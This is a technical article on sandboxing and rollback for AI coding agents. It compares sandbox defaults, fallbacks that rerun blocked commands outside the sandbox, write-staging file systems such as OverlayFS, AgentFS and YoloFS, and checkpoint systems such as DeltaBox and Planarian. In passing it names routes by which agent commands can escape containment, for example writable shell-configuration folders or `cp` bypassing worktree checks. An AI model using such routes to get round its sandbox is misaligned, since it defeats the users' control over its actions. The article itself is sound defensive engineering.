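The sandboxes also differ in what they let the agent read. Copilot CLI's sandbox allows reading selected system and tool folders but not the whole home directory, which partly offsets the risk of its open network. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile allows broad reading and network access, so it guards against stray writes but does little to stop a program from stealing a key. Cursor also allows reading outside the workspace by default, but in October 2026 it added a setting that asks the user first.

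Products that share a brand name can have different sandbox defaults. Copilot CLI blocks the local network by default, but GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* states that the Copilot app allows both local network and internet access.

### When the sandbox blocks a command

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The company measured this itself and did not report the number of sessions or the kinds of task, so other users may see a different reduction. The figure also does not measure harm. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, a shell command can change project files without a prompt even when the built-in editor would have needed approval, so some of the missing prompts would have been for changes that can still destroy work.

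The prompts that remain often come from blocked commands. Landlock, bubblewrap and Docker apply rules set before the command starts. As Zhong and colleagues point out, these tools can't pause an unexpected file access while the user decides. Instead, the command fails, and the harness may offer to run it again outside the sandbox. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot all have some form of this fallback.

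Rerunning a command outside the sandbox removes every restriction, even though the command may have needed only one more permission. For example, a package manager might fail because it can't write to its cache in the home directory. Outside the sandbox it can write there, but its install scripts can also read the SSH key and contact any server. In Copilot CLI, sandboxed commands receive placeholders for Git credentials and any other tokens the user chose to mask, and a proxy inserts the real values only for approved hosts. Commands outside the sandbox receive the real values directly. The failed attempt may also have completed part of its work, so the second run can start from a different state.

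Adding the missing permission is usually safer than running the command outside the sandbox. For the upgrade, the developer could allow writes to the package cache and connections to the registry before the session starts. Copilot CLI can show which paths and network settings would apply to a command such as `npm install` without running it. Any new writable folder needs some thought, because a folder that contains programs or shell configuration gives the agent a way to run code outside the sandbox later.

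Some harnesses can limit an approval to the specific access a command needs. Gemini CLI's "sandbox expansion" lists the extra folders or network access that a command needs and grants them for that run. Zed can prompt the user about one host or one path, and the user can allow it for a single action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Claude Code does something similar for new network domains, and the approved command stays in the sandbox.

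Other failures come from the tool itself. The JavaScript test runner `jest` can hang in Claude Code's sandbox because of a file-watching program, and turning that program off fixes it. Docker commands don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic's documented solution is to exclude them from it, so they always run with full access to the host. A task that depends on Docker is a good reason to choose a microVM with its own Docker Engine.

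When an agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, Cursor uses a model called a classifier to judge whether the action is safe. Codex can use a reviewing agent for this. This interrupts the user less, but approved commands still run outside the sandbox, and Cursor acknowledges that its classifier sometimes allows unsafe actions and blocks safe ones. Claude Code's strict mode doesn't allow such requests, so every command must run in the sandbox unless it is on a list of exceptions. A company's administrator can require strict mode but can't stop developers from adding to that list.

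### Confirming that the boundary exists

Enabling the sandbox in settings does not guarantee that it is running. Ubuntu 24.04's default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without a sandbox. A user who leaves the agent to work alone may never see the warning. The `failIfUnavailable` setting stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic's separate runtime starts with restrictive defaults if its settings file is missing, so a successful start doesn't prove that the user's rules have loaded.

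In 2026, developers reported that agents under test had acted on real outside systems, in some cases because of misconfigured environments. Whoever sets up a sandbox therefore has to check that it blocks what it should before relying on it. Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox, so a user can try to write a harmless file outside the project and see whether the write fails. In Copilot CLI, `/sandbox status` shows whether the current session is sandboxed, which matters because turning the sandbox on in one session doesn't affect others already open.

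## Staging writes so that the original files stay untouched

By default, Docker Sandboxes mounts the project folder it is started in directly, with write access. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent and the host then share the same files, so a change appears on the host as soon as the agent writes it. In the HTTP library upgrade, the agent would be editing the developer's base files from its first change to the dependency list, with no staged changes to discard.

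A direct mount can also expose files outside the project. A hard link is a second name for the same file on disk. If a file in the project is also linked from somewhere else, the agent can change it for both locations by editing it in the project, and path-based access rules don't prevent this. Some package managers, such as pnpm for JavaScript, use hard links to save space. With pnpm, a project's dependency folder may contain hard links to a store that all the user's projects share, so an agent that patches a library in one project may patch it in the others too. Symbolic links, which only hold the path of another file, are less of a problem because Docker doesn't follow them out of the workspace.

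Direct mounting is popular because it is convenient. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* recommends it for work where the user and the agent take turns, since each edit appears immediately in the user's editor. With direct mounting, the user needs Git or a backup to undo a mistake.

### Where the writes can go instead

Each of these methods gives the agent somewhere else to write. They differ in how much of the disk they cover and how much data they copy.

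| Method | What it stages | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Edits to a fresh checkout | Uncommitted work, ignored files, the shared `.git` folder | Another checkout, and reinstalling dependencies |
| Git clone | Edits to a fresh checkout and its Git history | Uncommitted work, ignored files | As for a worktree, plus a copy of the history |
| Full copy | Everything in the folder | Files elsewhere, including those that links lead to | Time and space for the whole folder |
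| File-system clone | The same as a full copy | The same as a full copy | Little space, but the disk's format must support it |
| OverlayFS | Everything under the mounted folder | Files outside the mount | Copying a whole file on its first write or rename |
| AgentFS | Everything in the working directory | Some home folders that stay directly writable | Copying a whole file on its first write |
| YoloFS | The whole file system | Changes that don't go through the file system | Copying a whole file on its first write, and a kernel module |

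With the first four, the original folder is still at its original path, and a script that contains this path can write to the folder. A copy protects the originals only if the sandbox also hides them or makes them read-only.

### Git worktrees and clones

A Git worktree is an extra working folder for a repository, with its own files and branch. This is the easiest method to adopt because developers already have Git and can review the agent's work as an ordinary branch. Claude Code creates a worktree when the user starts it with `--worktree`.

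Git fills the new folder with the tracked files from one commit. Anthropic warns that untracked files such as `.env` are absent and that someone has to install the dependencies again. The developer's uncommitted edits are missing too. By default, Claude Code starts from the remote repository's main branch, so the worktree also lacks any commits she hasn't pushed. She can include those by setting `worktree.baseRef` to `head`. Otherwise the agent might fix every call to the library's renamed function in last week's code and leave her newer calls broken.

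A developer can list ignored files in a `.worktreeinclude` file, and Claude Code will copy them into each new worktree. If one of those files contains a database password, tests that need it will run, but the agent will also be able to read it. The copying works in only one direction. If the agent corrects a setting in an ignored `.env` file, merging its branch won't bring the correction back.

All of a repository's worktrees share one `.git` folder, which limits what the agent can undo. Git keeps stashes in that folder, so the `git stash drop` that destroyed three days of one user's work would also have destroyed it from a worktree.

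To keep an agent in its worktree, Claude Code blocks built-in edits to files in the main checkout, commands that run there, and commands that redirect Git to it. But Anthropic acknowledges that none of these checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so `cp` or a shell redirect can still overwrite an original. Claude Code also puts worktrees inside the main project by default, under `.claude/worktrees/`, where a wrong relative path can lead to the originals. Turning on the shell sandbox prevents most of these writes because commands can then write only to the working directory. Git commands in the worktree can still change the shared `.git` folder, which they need to do to commit.

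Docker also offers two ways to protect the Git history. In the first, the user creates a worktree on the host and mounts only that folder in the sandbox. A worktree contains a small file that points to the shared `.git` folder, which doesn't exist inside the sandbox. This keeps the history safe, but the agent can't use Git to commit, create a branch or even check which files it has changed.

The other way is clone mode, in which Docker mounts the repository read-only and the agent works on a private clone inside the virtual machine. The clone has its own branches and configuration, so the agent can use Git freely. The user can fetch the agent's branch to see it, and her files don't change until she merges it or checks it out. Clone mode replaced the `--branch` option, according to Docker's release notes for version 0.31.0. That option gave the agent a separate branch but still mounted the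 whole repository, and Docker's *Workspace trust* described it as "a workflow convenience, not a security boundary".

In clone mode, the agent can still read everything in the repository folder. The read-only mount includes ignored files such as `.env`, even though Git never copied them into the clone. Fetching brings back only what the agent has committed to Git, not its ignored files or uncommitted edits.

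When a developer clones a repository by hand on the same disk, Git normally saves space by hard-linking the clone's history files to the original's. Deleting the clone doesn't harm the original, but a program that overwrites one of those files in place damages both repositories. The `--no-hardlinks` option makes Git copy the files instead.

Worktrees and clones suit source code better than other kinds of work. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents that use design files, model weights and database snapshots, objects that a worktree duplicates every file whether or not the agent will change it. In fact, a worktree duplicates only tracked files, so the agent may find nothing to work on if a project's large data files are outside Git.

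### Full copies and file-system clones

Copying the whole project folder captures what Git omits, including uncommitted edits, ignored files, installed dependencies and the `.git` folder. The agent can immediately run the tests on the project as the developer left it. Copying takes time and disk space, since a dependency folder can easily contain tens of thousands of small files. The copy also contains every secret in the original.

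Links in the copy can point to files outside it. For example, the project's `data` folder may be a symbolic link to `/home/user/datasets`. An ordinary recursive copy may preserve the link, and if the agent then empties `data` in its copy, it empties the real dataset folder. Python virtual environments cause a milder version of this problem. Their scripts contain the absolute path of the folder where the user created them, so running the copied installer can add packages to the original environment. Before relying on a copy, the developer should search it for absolute links and for files that contain the original path.

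A file-system clone looks like a full copy but uses copy-on-write. Apple's APFS and Linux's Btrfs both support this, through `cp -c` on macOS and `cp --reflink` on Linux. The clone shares small blocks of data with the original, so if the agent changes one record in a 10 GB database file, the disk stores new copies of only the changed blocks. Cloning a folder still takes some time because the tool has to create an entry for every file. Like a full copy, the clone includes any secrets in the folder and any links that point outside it.

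Ext4, the usual file system on Ubuntu, doesn't support such clones. TimeTravelContainer uses clones where the host supports them and copies whole files elsewhere. Btrfs and ZFS can also take a snapshot of an entire folder tree at once, but Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that this ties the sandbox to one type of file system, and that neither has a built-in way to commit a clone's changes to the original. Zhong and colleagues add that users would have to migrate their existing data. Recent Macs already use APFS, so migration is mainly a problem for Linux users.

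### How OverlayFS works

OverlayFS is part of the Linux kernel and does not copy anything in advance. It combines two folder trees into one view. The lower layer contains the base files, and the upper layer, which starts out empty, receives the changes. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, documents what happens to each operation. In the library upgrade, it would go like this:

1. **Mounting.** The sandbox gives OverlayFS the project as the lower layer, an empty folder as the upper layer, and a second empty folder for its own temporary work. The agent sees only the merged view.
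2. **Reading.** When the agent opens a file, OverlayFS looks for its name in both layers. It uses the upper version if there is one and the lower version if there isn't. For a folder that exists in both, it merges the two lists of names.
3. **The first write.** The agent opens the dependency list to change the version number. OverlayFS creates any missing parent folders in the upper layer, makes a file there with the same owner, permissions and timestamp, and copies the contents into it. This is called a copy-up. It covers the entire file, even if the program then changes one character or nothing at all.
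4. **Later writes.** These go straight to the upper copy.
5. **Deletion.** The package manager removes an old package. OverlayFS can't delete the base files, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer for each name it needs to hide. The agent sees neither the whiteout nor the file beneath it. If a new folder replaces a deleted one of the same name, OverlayFS marks the new one as opaque so that the old contents don't reappear inside it.

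To discard everything, the sandbox unmounts the view and deletes the upper layer. OverlayFS has no command for committing changes, so another program has to copy the changed files into the project and turn each whiteout into a real deletion.

The upper layer has the same folder structure as the view that the agent sees, so a staged file's contents must be stored under its current name. This can make renaming slow and use a lot of disk space. On an ordinary disk, renaming a 20 GB database backup changes a directory entry and takes almost no time. In OverlayFS, if the backup is a base file, the kernel first copies all 20 GB to the upper layer, then renames the copy and leaves a whiteout at the old name. An agent that reorganizes a folder of large files could fill the disk without changing their contents.

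Renaming a folder from the lower layer fails by default. OverlayFS returns the error that programs normally get when they try to move files between disks. The `mv` command responds by copying the whole tree, but a program that doesn't handle the error may stop. The `redirect_dir` option avoids the error by recording the folder's original location, though it doesn't help with renaming single files.

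Even changing a file's permissions triggers a full copy-up unless the administrator has enabled metadata-only copying. Copy-up also normally breaks hard links, so when the agent edits a base file that has several names, the other names keep the old contents. This can cause problems for a program that relies on the link, but it also prevents the edit from reaching a shared package store, which it could reach through a direct mount.

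Nobody may change the lower layer while the overlay is mounted, and this is the restriction most likely to affect a working developer. Brown describes the result of changing it as undefined, although it won't crash the system. If the developer keeps editing her project while the agent runs, the agent may see a mixture of old and new files. She can avoid this by pausing her work or by using a file-system clone as the lower layer.

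Wang and Zheng list the need for root privileges as another drawback. Recent kernels don't always require root, and Brown documents an option intended for mounting without it. According to AgentFS's README, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, bubblewrap can provide similar isolation by making the whole disk read-only and putting a temporary overlay on the working directory. Bubblewrap keeps the overlay's changes in memory and discards them when the command ends, so it suits experiments the user doesn't intend to keep.

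### Staging without a kernel file system

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, uses the same two-layer arrangement but stores the changes in a SQLite database, which is a single ordinary file. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* describes how it works on each system. On Linux, it uses FUSE, which lets the kernel pass file operations to a normal program. On macOS, FUSE would require a third-party kernel extension, so AgentFS runs a small network file server on the user's machine and mounts that. Mac users can therefore stage writes with AgentFS, but not with OverlayFS or YoloFS.

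The user starts the agent with a command such as `agentfs run claude`. AgentFS puts its copy-on-write layer over the working directory and makes most other folders read-only. In Turso's example, the agent deletes the project's README, and `git status` on the host shows no change. In a second terminal that joins the session, the file is gone. When the work is finished, `agentfs diff` lists the changes. According to Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, the user has to apply them by hand or with a script. To discard them, the user deletes the database.

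Turso gives the example of a 10 GB project in which 1 MB of changes takes up about 1 MB in the database. That holds if the changed files are small, but AgentFS copies a file in full on its first write, so adding one line to a 1 GB log uses another gigabyte. It also handles a rename as a deletion followed by a new file, which suggests that large renames use about as many resources as they do in OverlayFS.

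The bigger weakness is the list of folders that AgentFS leaves directly writable so that tools keep working. For Claude Code, the list includes `~/.claude`, `~/.local` and `~/.npm`, and `/tmp` stays writable too. During the library upgrade, the package manager would add files to the real cache in the home directory, and discarding the session wouldn't remove them. Worse, a malicious install script could plant a program in `~/.local` or a hook in `~/.claude`. AgentFS isolates only writes to the working directory, and the agent can still read everything, although Turso calls the result "complete isolation".

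Wang and Zheng's BranchFS also uses FUSE, and it needs no root privileges. It stores each agent's changes in a separate layer and can commit them with one command. Wang and Zheng report that creating a layer takes less than 350 microseconds regardless of project size, and that committing a small change takes less than a millisecond. While a layer exists, the files beneath it are read-only within BranchFS. This prevents the mixture of old and new files that OverlayFS allows, but it also blocks other edits to those files through BranchFS.

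*Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that can stage writes without a separate file system. A supervising program intercepts the agent's system calls and redirects writes to another folder, and the user can commit, discard or keep the results. Sandlock can also use BranchFS, which avoids routing every call through the supervisor and lets the user set a storage limit. When the limit is reached, the agent's programs get an ordinary "disk full" error. Without a limit, an agent that writes endlessly to a staging area can fill the user's real disk, even though the original files stay intact.

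### How YoloFS keeps names apart from contents

YoloFS covers the entire file system, including the home directory. Each agent command runs with YoloFS as its root, so no path bypasses staging. Writes to the package cache or shell configuration are staged just like writes to the source code. Links can't bypass staging either, because their targets are also inside YoloFS.

Its design starts from the problem of renaming in OverlayFS. Zhong and colleagues observed that only the agent's view needs to have the right folder structure. The stored contents can be arranged in any way, provided that the system knows which contents belong to which path. YoloFS uses three structures to do this:

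- The **flat file store** is a single directory that holds the contents of new and changed files. Each file has a number instead of a name.
- The **override tree** is a map in the kernel's memory. For each path that the agent has affected, it points to a numbered file in the store, to a location among the base files, or to nothing, which means that the path no longer exists. A path without an entry leads to the base file as usual.
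- The **session journal** is a file to which the kernel adds a line whenever the override tree changes.

Renaming the 20 GB backup now takes two changes to the tree and copies no data. The new name points to the backup's existing location among the base files, and the old name points to nothing. Editing the backup would still require copying all 20 GB because YoloFS, like OverlayFS, copies a whole base file when a program opens it for writing. If the program empties the file as it opens it, YoloFS skips the copy and creates an empty file in the store.

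The kernel handles every file operation using the tree, which is fast because it is in memory, and never reads the journal. A separate command-line program reads the journal to work out what the session changed, and can use the journal to rebuild the tree after a crash. YoloFS's checkpoints use the same journal.

### Six operations on one folder

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with six system calls. The base folder `a/` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent's program empties one file, deletes another and moves the folder.

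| Operation | Added to the journal | Change in the override tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | Stage `a/x` as file 1 | `a/x` points to staged file 1 |
| 2. Write new text to it | Nothing | None |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | Delete `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to staged file 1, `a/x` to nothing |
| 5. Create the folder `c/` | Stage `c/` as folder 2 | `c/` points to staged folder 2 |
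| 6. Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | `c/b/` points to the base folder `a/`, and `a/` to nothing |

The second operation adds nothing to the journal because the path still points to the same staged file. It changes only that file's contents, which are in the store. In the fourth operation, the name `a/y` takes over the pointer to staged file 1, while the new text stays where it is. The deletion from the third operation no longer affects the view.

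The last operation moves a folder that contains both changed and unchanged files. YoloFS moves the entries for `x` and `y` along with it, so `c/b/x` now points to nothing and `c/b/y` points to staged file 1. YoloFS has no entry for `z`. If the agent opens `c/b/z`, YoloFS finds that `c/b/` stands for the base folder `a/` and looks for `z` there.

The agent therefore sees a folder `c/b/` containing `y`, with the text written in the second operation, and an untouched `z`. The folder `a/` appears to be gone. On the real disk, `a/` is still there with its original `x`, `y` and `z`, and `c/` doesn't exist. In OverlayFS's default configuration, the last rename would have failed, and `mv` would have copied everything in the folder instead, including `z`.

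To prepare the review, the command-line program replays the journal and compares the resulting tree with the base files. It reports that `a/` became `c/b/`, that `x` was deleted and that `y` was modified. The report shows only the net effect, so it doesn't show that the new `y` began as `x`. Leaving out the intermediate steps usually helps the reviewer, because a long session may create and delete thousands of temporary files.

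### What staging costs in speed

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS, OverlayFS and BranchFS with plain Ext4 on a server with a 16-core AMD processor, 128 GB of memory and a SATA solid-state drive, running Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux 6.8. One test read and wrote a 1 GB file in 4 KB pieces. The percentages show the difference in throughput from Ext4.

| Operation | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
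|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

YoloFS's differences are about as small as the variation between runs on Ext4. OverlayFS is slower than suggested by Brown's documentation, which describes access to a file after copy-up as direct. When data must be read from disk, the disk is so slow that the extra layer hardly affects the speed.

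The file was already in the staging area when this test began, so the results exclude the copy each system makes when an agent first opens a large base file for writing. Someone whose agent edits big databases or disk images would notice that copy much more than a later difference of a few percent.

YoloFS was also faster than OverlayFS at most operations on names and folders, such as listing and renaming. For staged files it was sometimes faster than Ext4, because it could handle the operations from memory. BranchFS was more than 20 times slower than the others at these operations. Their speed matters in software projects, where a build or a package installation handles thousands of small files.

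A more realistic test used a script to follow a developer's work on the Linux kernel, based on a real series of patches. The script created a Git worktree and built the kernel. For each patch, it searched and read the relevant files, made the changes, rebuilt the kernel and made a Git commit. At the end, it committed all the staged changes to the base files. YoloFS took 3.5 seconds longer than Ext4, all of it spent committing more than 100,000 files, at less than 35 microseconds per file.

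OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS on this workload, partly because Zhong and colleagues made it imitate YoloFS's checkpoints by remounting it with another layer each time. A user who needs only one upper layer, to keep or discard at the end, would probably see a smaller slowdown. BranchFS couldn't get past the first build because of a bug, and it added more than two minutes to a build that normally took 20 seconds. BranchFS may create layers in microseconds, but that helps little if every compilation inside them takes several times as long.

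YoloFS's designers chose the workloads and ran all these tests on one machine. The results are plausible because the design explains them, but they don't show how YoloFS performs on a laptop or over a year of daily use.

YoloFS is also harder to install than the alternatives. Part of it is a kernel module, as YoloFS's *Design and implementation* describes, so an administrator has to load it. A bug in the module could crash the whole machine, whereas a crash in a FUSE program normally affects only its own mount. YoloFS supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, the default kernels of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. On a Mac or Windows computer, it would have to run in a Linux virtual machine, where it would stage changes to the virtual machine's disk. It could stage changes to a project folder mounted from the host only if it worked on top of the shared mount, which Zhong and colleagues didn't test.

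## Taking checkpoints and rolling back during a session

With staging, the user makes a single decision at the end that covers the whole session. If the agent has worked on the HTTP library upgrade for an hour and its last command ruins a configuration file, the developer can repair the file by hand or discard the hour's work. With a checkpoint after each command, she would lose only the last command's changes. This works if the checkpoint contains everything the session depends on and someone notices the damage while a clean checkpoint still exists.

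### What a checkpoint has to hold

Files are the easiest thing to save, and many tools save nothing else. If a test suite starts a database server and fills it with trial data, and the agent then rolls the files back to before the tests, the server keeps running. It keeps recently used records in memory, so it can still return rows that no longer exist on disk. It also has its data files open, and on Linux a program can keep writing to an open file after another program deletes it. New records may therefore go into a deleted file and be lost when the server stops. The next test run could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

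*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sandbox has to restore files and process memory together. If a Python process keeps running while its files are rolled back, it still has the modules it loaded before the rollback. Restoring only the process leaves its memory describing files that commands run after the checkpoint have changed.

The conversation can also stop matching what is on disk. If it still shows that the installation succeeded, the model may go on writing code for a version that isn't there. Google warns Gemini CLI users who revert only the code that they may need to tell the model about it. The command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can create the opposite mismatch. According to Kiro's *Rewind*, rewinding starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the files as they are. The model then has no record of edits that are already on disk,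 and may make them again.

### What restored memory repeats

Restoring process memory can also cause problems, because it brings back details that were true only at the moment of the checkpoint. Many programs choose a random seed when they start and calculate all their later random numbers from it. If the sandbox restores such a program twice from one checkpoint, both runs produce the same numbers. This is harmless in most tests, but if the program uses the numbers for order references or login secrets, two attempts can generate the same reference, or a secret from one attempt can reappear in the next. Restoring a whole virtual machine can also repeat the kernel's random numbers, unless the kernel detects the restore and reseeds.

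Other contents of memory go stale. An access token may have expired since the checkpoint, or the login service may have replaced it, so servers refuse requests from the restored program that they accepted the first time. A careful restore renews tokens and reseeds random number generators before the agent continues.

Network connections are harder because rolling back the sandbox doesn't roll back the machine at the other end. Dong and colleagues note that the usual Python libraries for calling models keep connections and background threads open. A copy of such a process can have half-open connections and locks that no surviving thread will release. Their sandbox moves these connections into a separate proxy process and leaves the proxy out of the checkpoint. The proxy doesn't undo remote actions, so if the agent rolls back and reruns the tests, the payment company receives a second trial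 order.

### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for tree search, which rolls back constantly because the agent tries several next steps from the same point, scores the results and returns to the most promising one. In the searches they analysed, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so a full copy at each checkpoint would mostly duplicate unchanged data.

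DeltaBox takes a checkpoint as follows:

1. It waits until the agent's process has finished an action and is idle, waiting for the model's reply. No file is half-written at that point.
2. The process forks, which means that the kernel creates a second process sharing the first one's memory until either of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the second process and keeps it as a template.
3. DeltaFS, a modified OverlayFS, makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. Standard OverlayFS can't change its layers while the agent has files open.
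4. In the background, a Linux tool called CRIU writes the changed memory to disk, in case DeltaBox later has to drop the template.

To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches to the checkpoint's layers, and forks the template. The new process waits until the file switch finishes, so it never runs against the wrong files. DeltaFS stores its layers on a disk format that supports file-system clones, so an edit to a large file copies only the 4 KB blocks it changes.

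The tests used bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on real Python projects, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores per search. A checkpoint took 10.83 ms on average, all of it overlapping with the wait for the model. A restore took 1.86 ms from a template and 9.29 ms from disk. Dong and colleagues measured the last three rows of the comparison below on these tasks and give ranges for the others.

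| Method | Files | Process memory | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docker commit` and restart | Yes | No | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Yes | No | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 11 ms | 2 ms |

The `docker commit` command saves a container's changed files as a new image, and it takes longer when more data has changed. A Firecracker snapshot saves the virtual machine's memory, but the disk has to be saved with a separate tool. When Dong and colleagues combined it with a disk snapshot, a checkpoint took 648 ms and a restore took 2.6 s. CubeSandbox and E2B, two products that run agents in virtual machines, save both memory and disk but have to pause and resume the whole machine.

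The method that saved no process state was the slowest to restore a checkpoint. It copied the project folder back, restarted the agent's process and repeated every earlier command, which took 14.2 s on average. Copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

Over complete searches, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time spent on the model and its commands, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox 74–104%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each branch of a search its own virtual machine. DeltaBox runs all the branches as processes in one machine with a shared kernel, so it restores less and separates the branches less strongly.

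DeltaBox also doesn't checkpoint files outside the task's repository, so in the library upgrade, the package cache in the home directory would keep whatever the abandoned attempt had put there. DeltaBox uses templates only when no threads or child processes are running, so the background database server would force a slower restore of the whole process tree from disk. Without a limit on templates, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so DeltaBox can cap their number and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer reach.

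### Telling the agent about the rollback

After a DeltaBox rollback, the restored process resumes from the checkpoint. If the harness runs inside that process, the rollback also reverts the conversation, so the model no longer sees the failed attempt. This suits tree search, where a controlling program outside the sandbox keeps the scores. An agent working alone would lose the evidence of what went wrong and could easily repeat the mistake.

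*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and never rewinds the conversation. It restores the environment and gives the harness a notice to append to the conversation. The notice reports the rollback, describes the restored state and lists the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point. The model can then see that the installation is gone and why it failed. It still has to act on the notice, and models sometimes ignore what they read, so this guarantee is weaker than the one for the files.

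Planarian calls its checkpoints statepoints. To take one, it waits for running tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes every process in the agent's container. It then saves the memory with CRIU and the files with a ZFS snapshot, and records how far the agent has got in its calls to outside services. The statepoint becomes available only if all these steps succeed. Planarian can later reverse the calls to some services, such as a database.

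Guo and colleagues also sped up the first checkpoint after each rollback. CRIU normally saves only the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint, but the kernel marks all of a restored process's memory as changed, so the next checkpoint has to save all of it. Planarian clears those marks before the process resumes. With 8 GB of memory in use, this made that checkpoint 11 times faster than with CRIU's standard method.

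The evaluation measured how much longer tasks took with a checkpoint after each tool call. The comparison system used the same harness with Podman's built-in checkpoints, which export the full state each time.

| Workload | Planarian | Full checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks (DevOps-Gym) | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks (Bird-interact-lite) | 3% | Not tested |

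These runs replayed recorded tool calls, so they measure the overhead of checkpoints, not whether rollback helped the agent. Guo and colleagues tested whether it helped in three games. An agent that could return to earlier checkpoints scored 15 times as much in Mario as one that couldn't, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain didn't come from rollback, since a version that took checkpoints but never rolled back also beat the plain agent, perhaps because the checkpoints changed the timing of the game. Rollback is also unusually valuable in a game where one mistake ends the round.

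An agent's total running time depends only partly on checkpoint speed. In a tree search on the same system-administration tasks, full checkpoints took 10 times as long as Planarian's, but the whole search took only 9% longer because the model's inference time hid most of the delay. A developer whose agent rolls back twice in an afternoon would hardly notice whether each rollback takes 10 ms or half a second. Coverage should matter more than speed when she chooses a tool, because she would notice if a rollback failed to restore a database server or package cache.

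### What product checkpoints save

Checkpoints in current coding tools are simpler. They restore files, the conversation or both, and the database server keeps running during any restore.

| Feature | When it saves | What it can restore | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/rewind` | At each user prompt | Edits by the built-in tools, the conversation | Shell changes |
| Gemini CLI `/restore` | Before a built-in edit, if enabled | All project files, the conversation, the pending tool call | Files outside the project |
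| Copilot CLI `/undo` | At each user prompt | The whole workspace, the conversation | Also reverts the user's own edits |
| Kiro CLI `/rewind` | At each turn | The conversation | All file changes |

Claude Code's checkpoints can be far apart during unattended work. If the developer types one request and the agent works for an hour, the only checkpoint is from before that hour. Rewinding to it would restore the old version number and source code, but the new library would stay in the dependency folder because the package manager ran through the shell. The old code would then run against the new library for the first time.

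Anthropic also says that a rewind usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts, and that it skips symbolic and hard links, including files that pnpm has linked into place. Claude Code keeps file versions for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The main restriction, that checkpoints ignore changes made through shell commands, also applies to Anthropic's software kit for developers who build their own agents.

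Gemini CLI has separate rewind and `/restore` commands. Rewind reverses only changes made by the built-in editing tools, while `/restore` is broader. Google's *Checkpointing* describes how the harness copies the project's files into a second, hidden Git repository when the user approves a built-in edit. The harness also saves the conversation and the edit it was about to make, and it offers that edit again after a restore. Checkpointing is off by default. Shell commands don't trigger checkpoints, so the last checkpoint before a destructive command may be many commands earlier. The hidden repository is in the user's home directory, so an agent that deleted that directory would delete the checkpoints too.

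Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace each time the user enters a prompt. Restoring a snapshot undoes file changes made by shell commands, but GitHub warns that it also reverts manual edits and deletes any file created since the snapshot, whether or not Git tracks it. If a developer wrote a new test file by hand while the agent was working, rolling back the agent's mistake would delete that file.

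Both weaknesses arise because the agent and the user write to the same folder. A tool that records only its own edits misses changes made by shell commands, and one that restores the whole folder can't separate the agent's changes from the user's. A staging sandbox keeps the agent's writes separate, so a rollback can reverse every file change the agent made without affecting the user's changes.

### Snapshots and travel in YoloFS

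YoloFS takes a checkpoint after every command by default, including shell commands. YoloFS calls a checkpoint a "snapshot" and a rollback "travel". To take a checkpoint, the kernel adds a marker to the session journal and raises a counter. The next time a program opens an already staged file for writing, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate file and keeps the old one.

After each command, the agent sees which files the command created, changed or deleted. Each journal entry also records what the path pointed to before the change, so YoloFS can build this list from the entries since the last marker without replaying the whole session.

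YoloFS rolls back by replaying the journal up to the chosen marker, rebuilding the override tree (its map from paths to contents) as it was then, and installing it in the kernel. The journal keeps the later entries. Suppose the agent raises the version number, installs one release of the library, rolls back, tries another release, and finds that the first was better. It can return to the first installation and continue from there, and YoloFS skips the second attempt when it rebuilds the current state. Zhong and colleagues contrast this with a ZFS rollback, which discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

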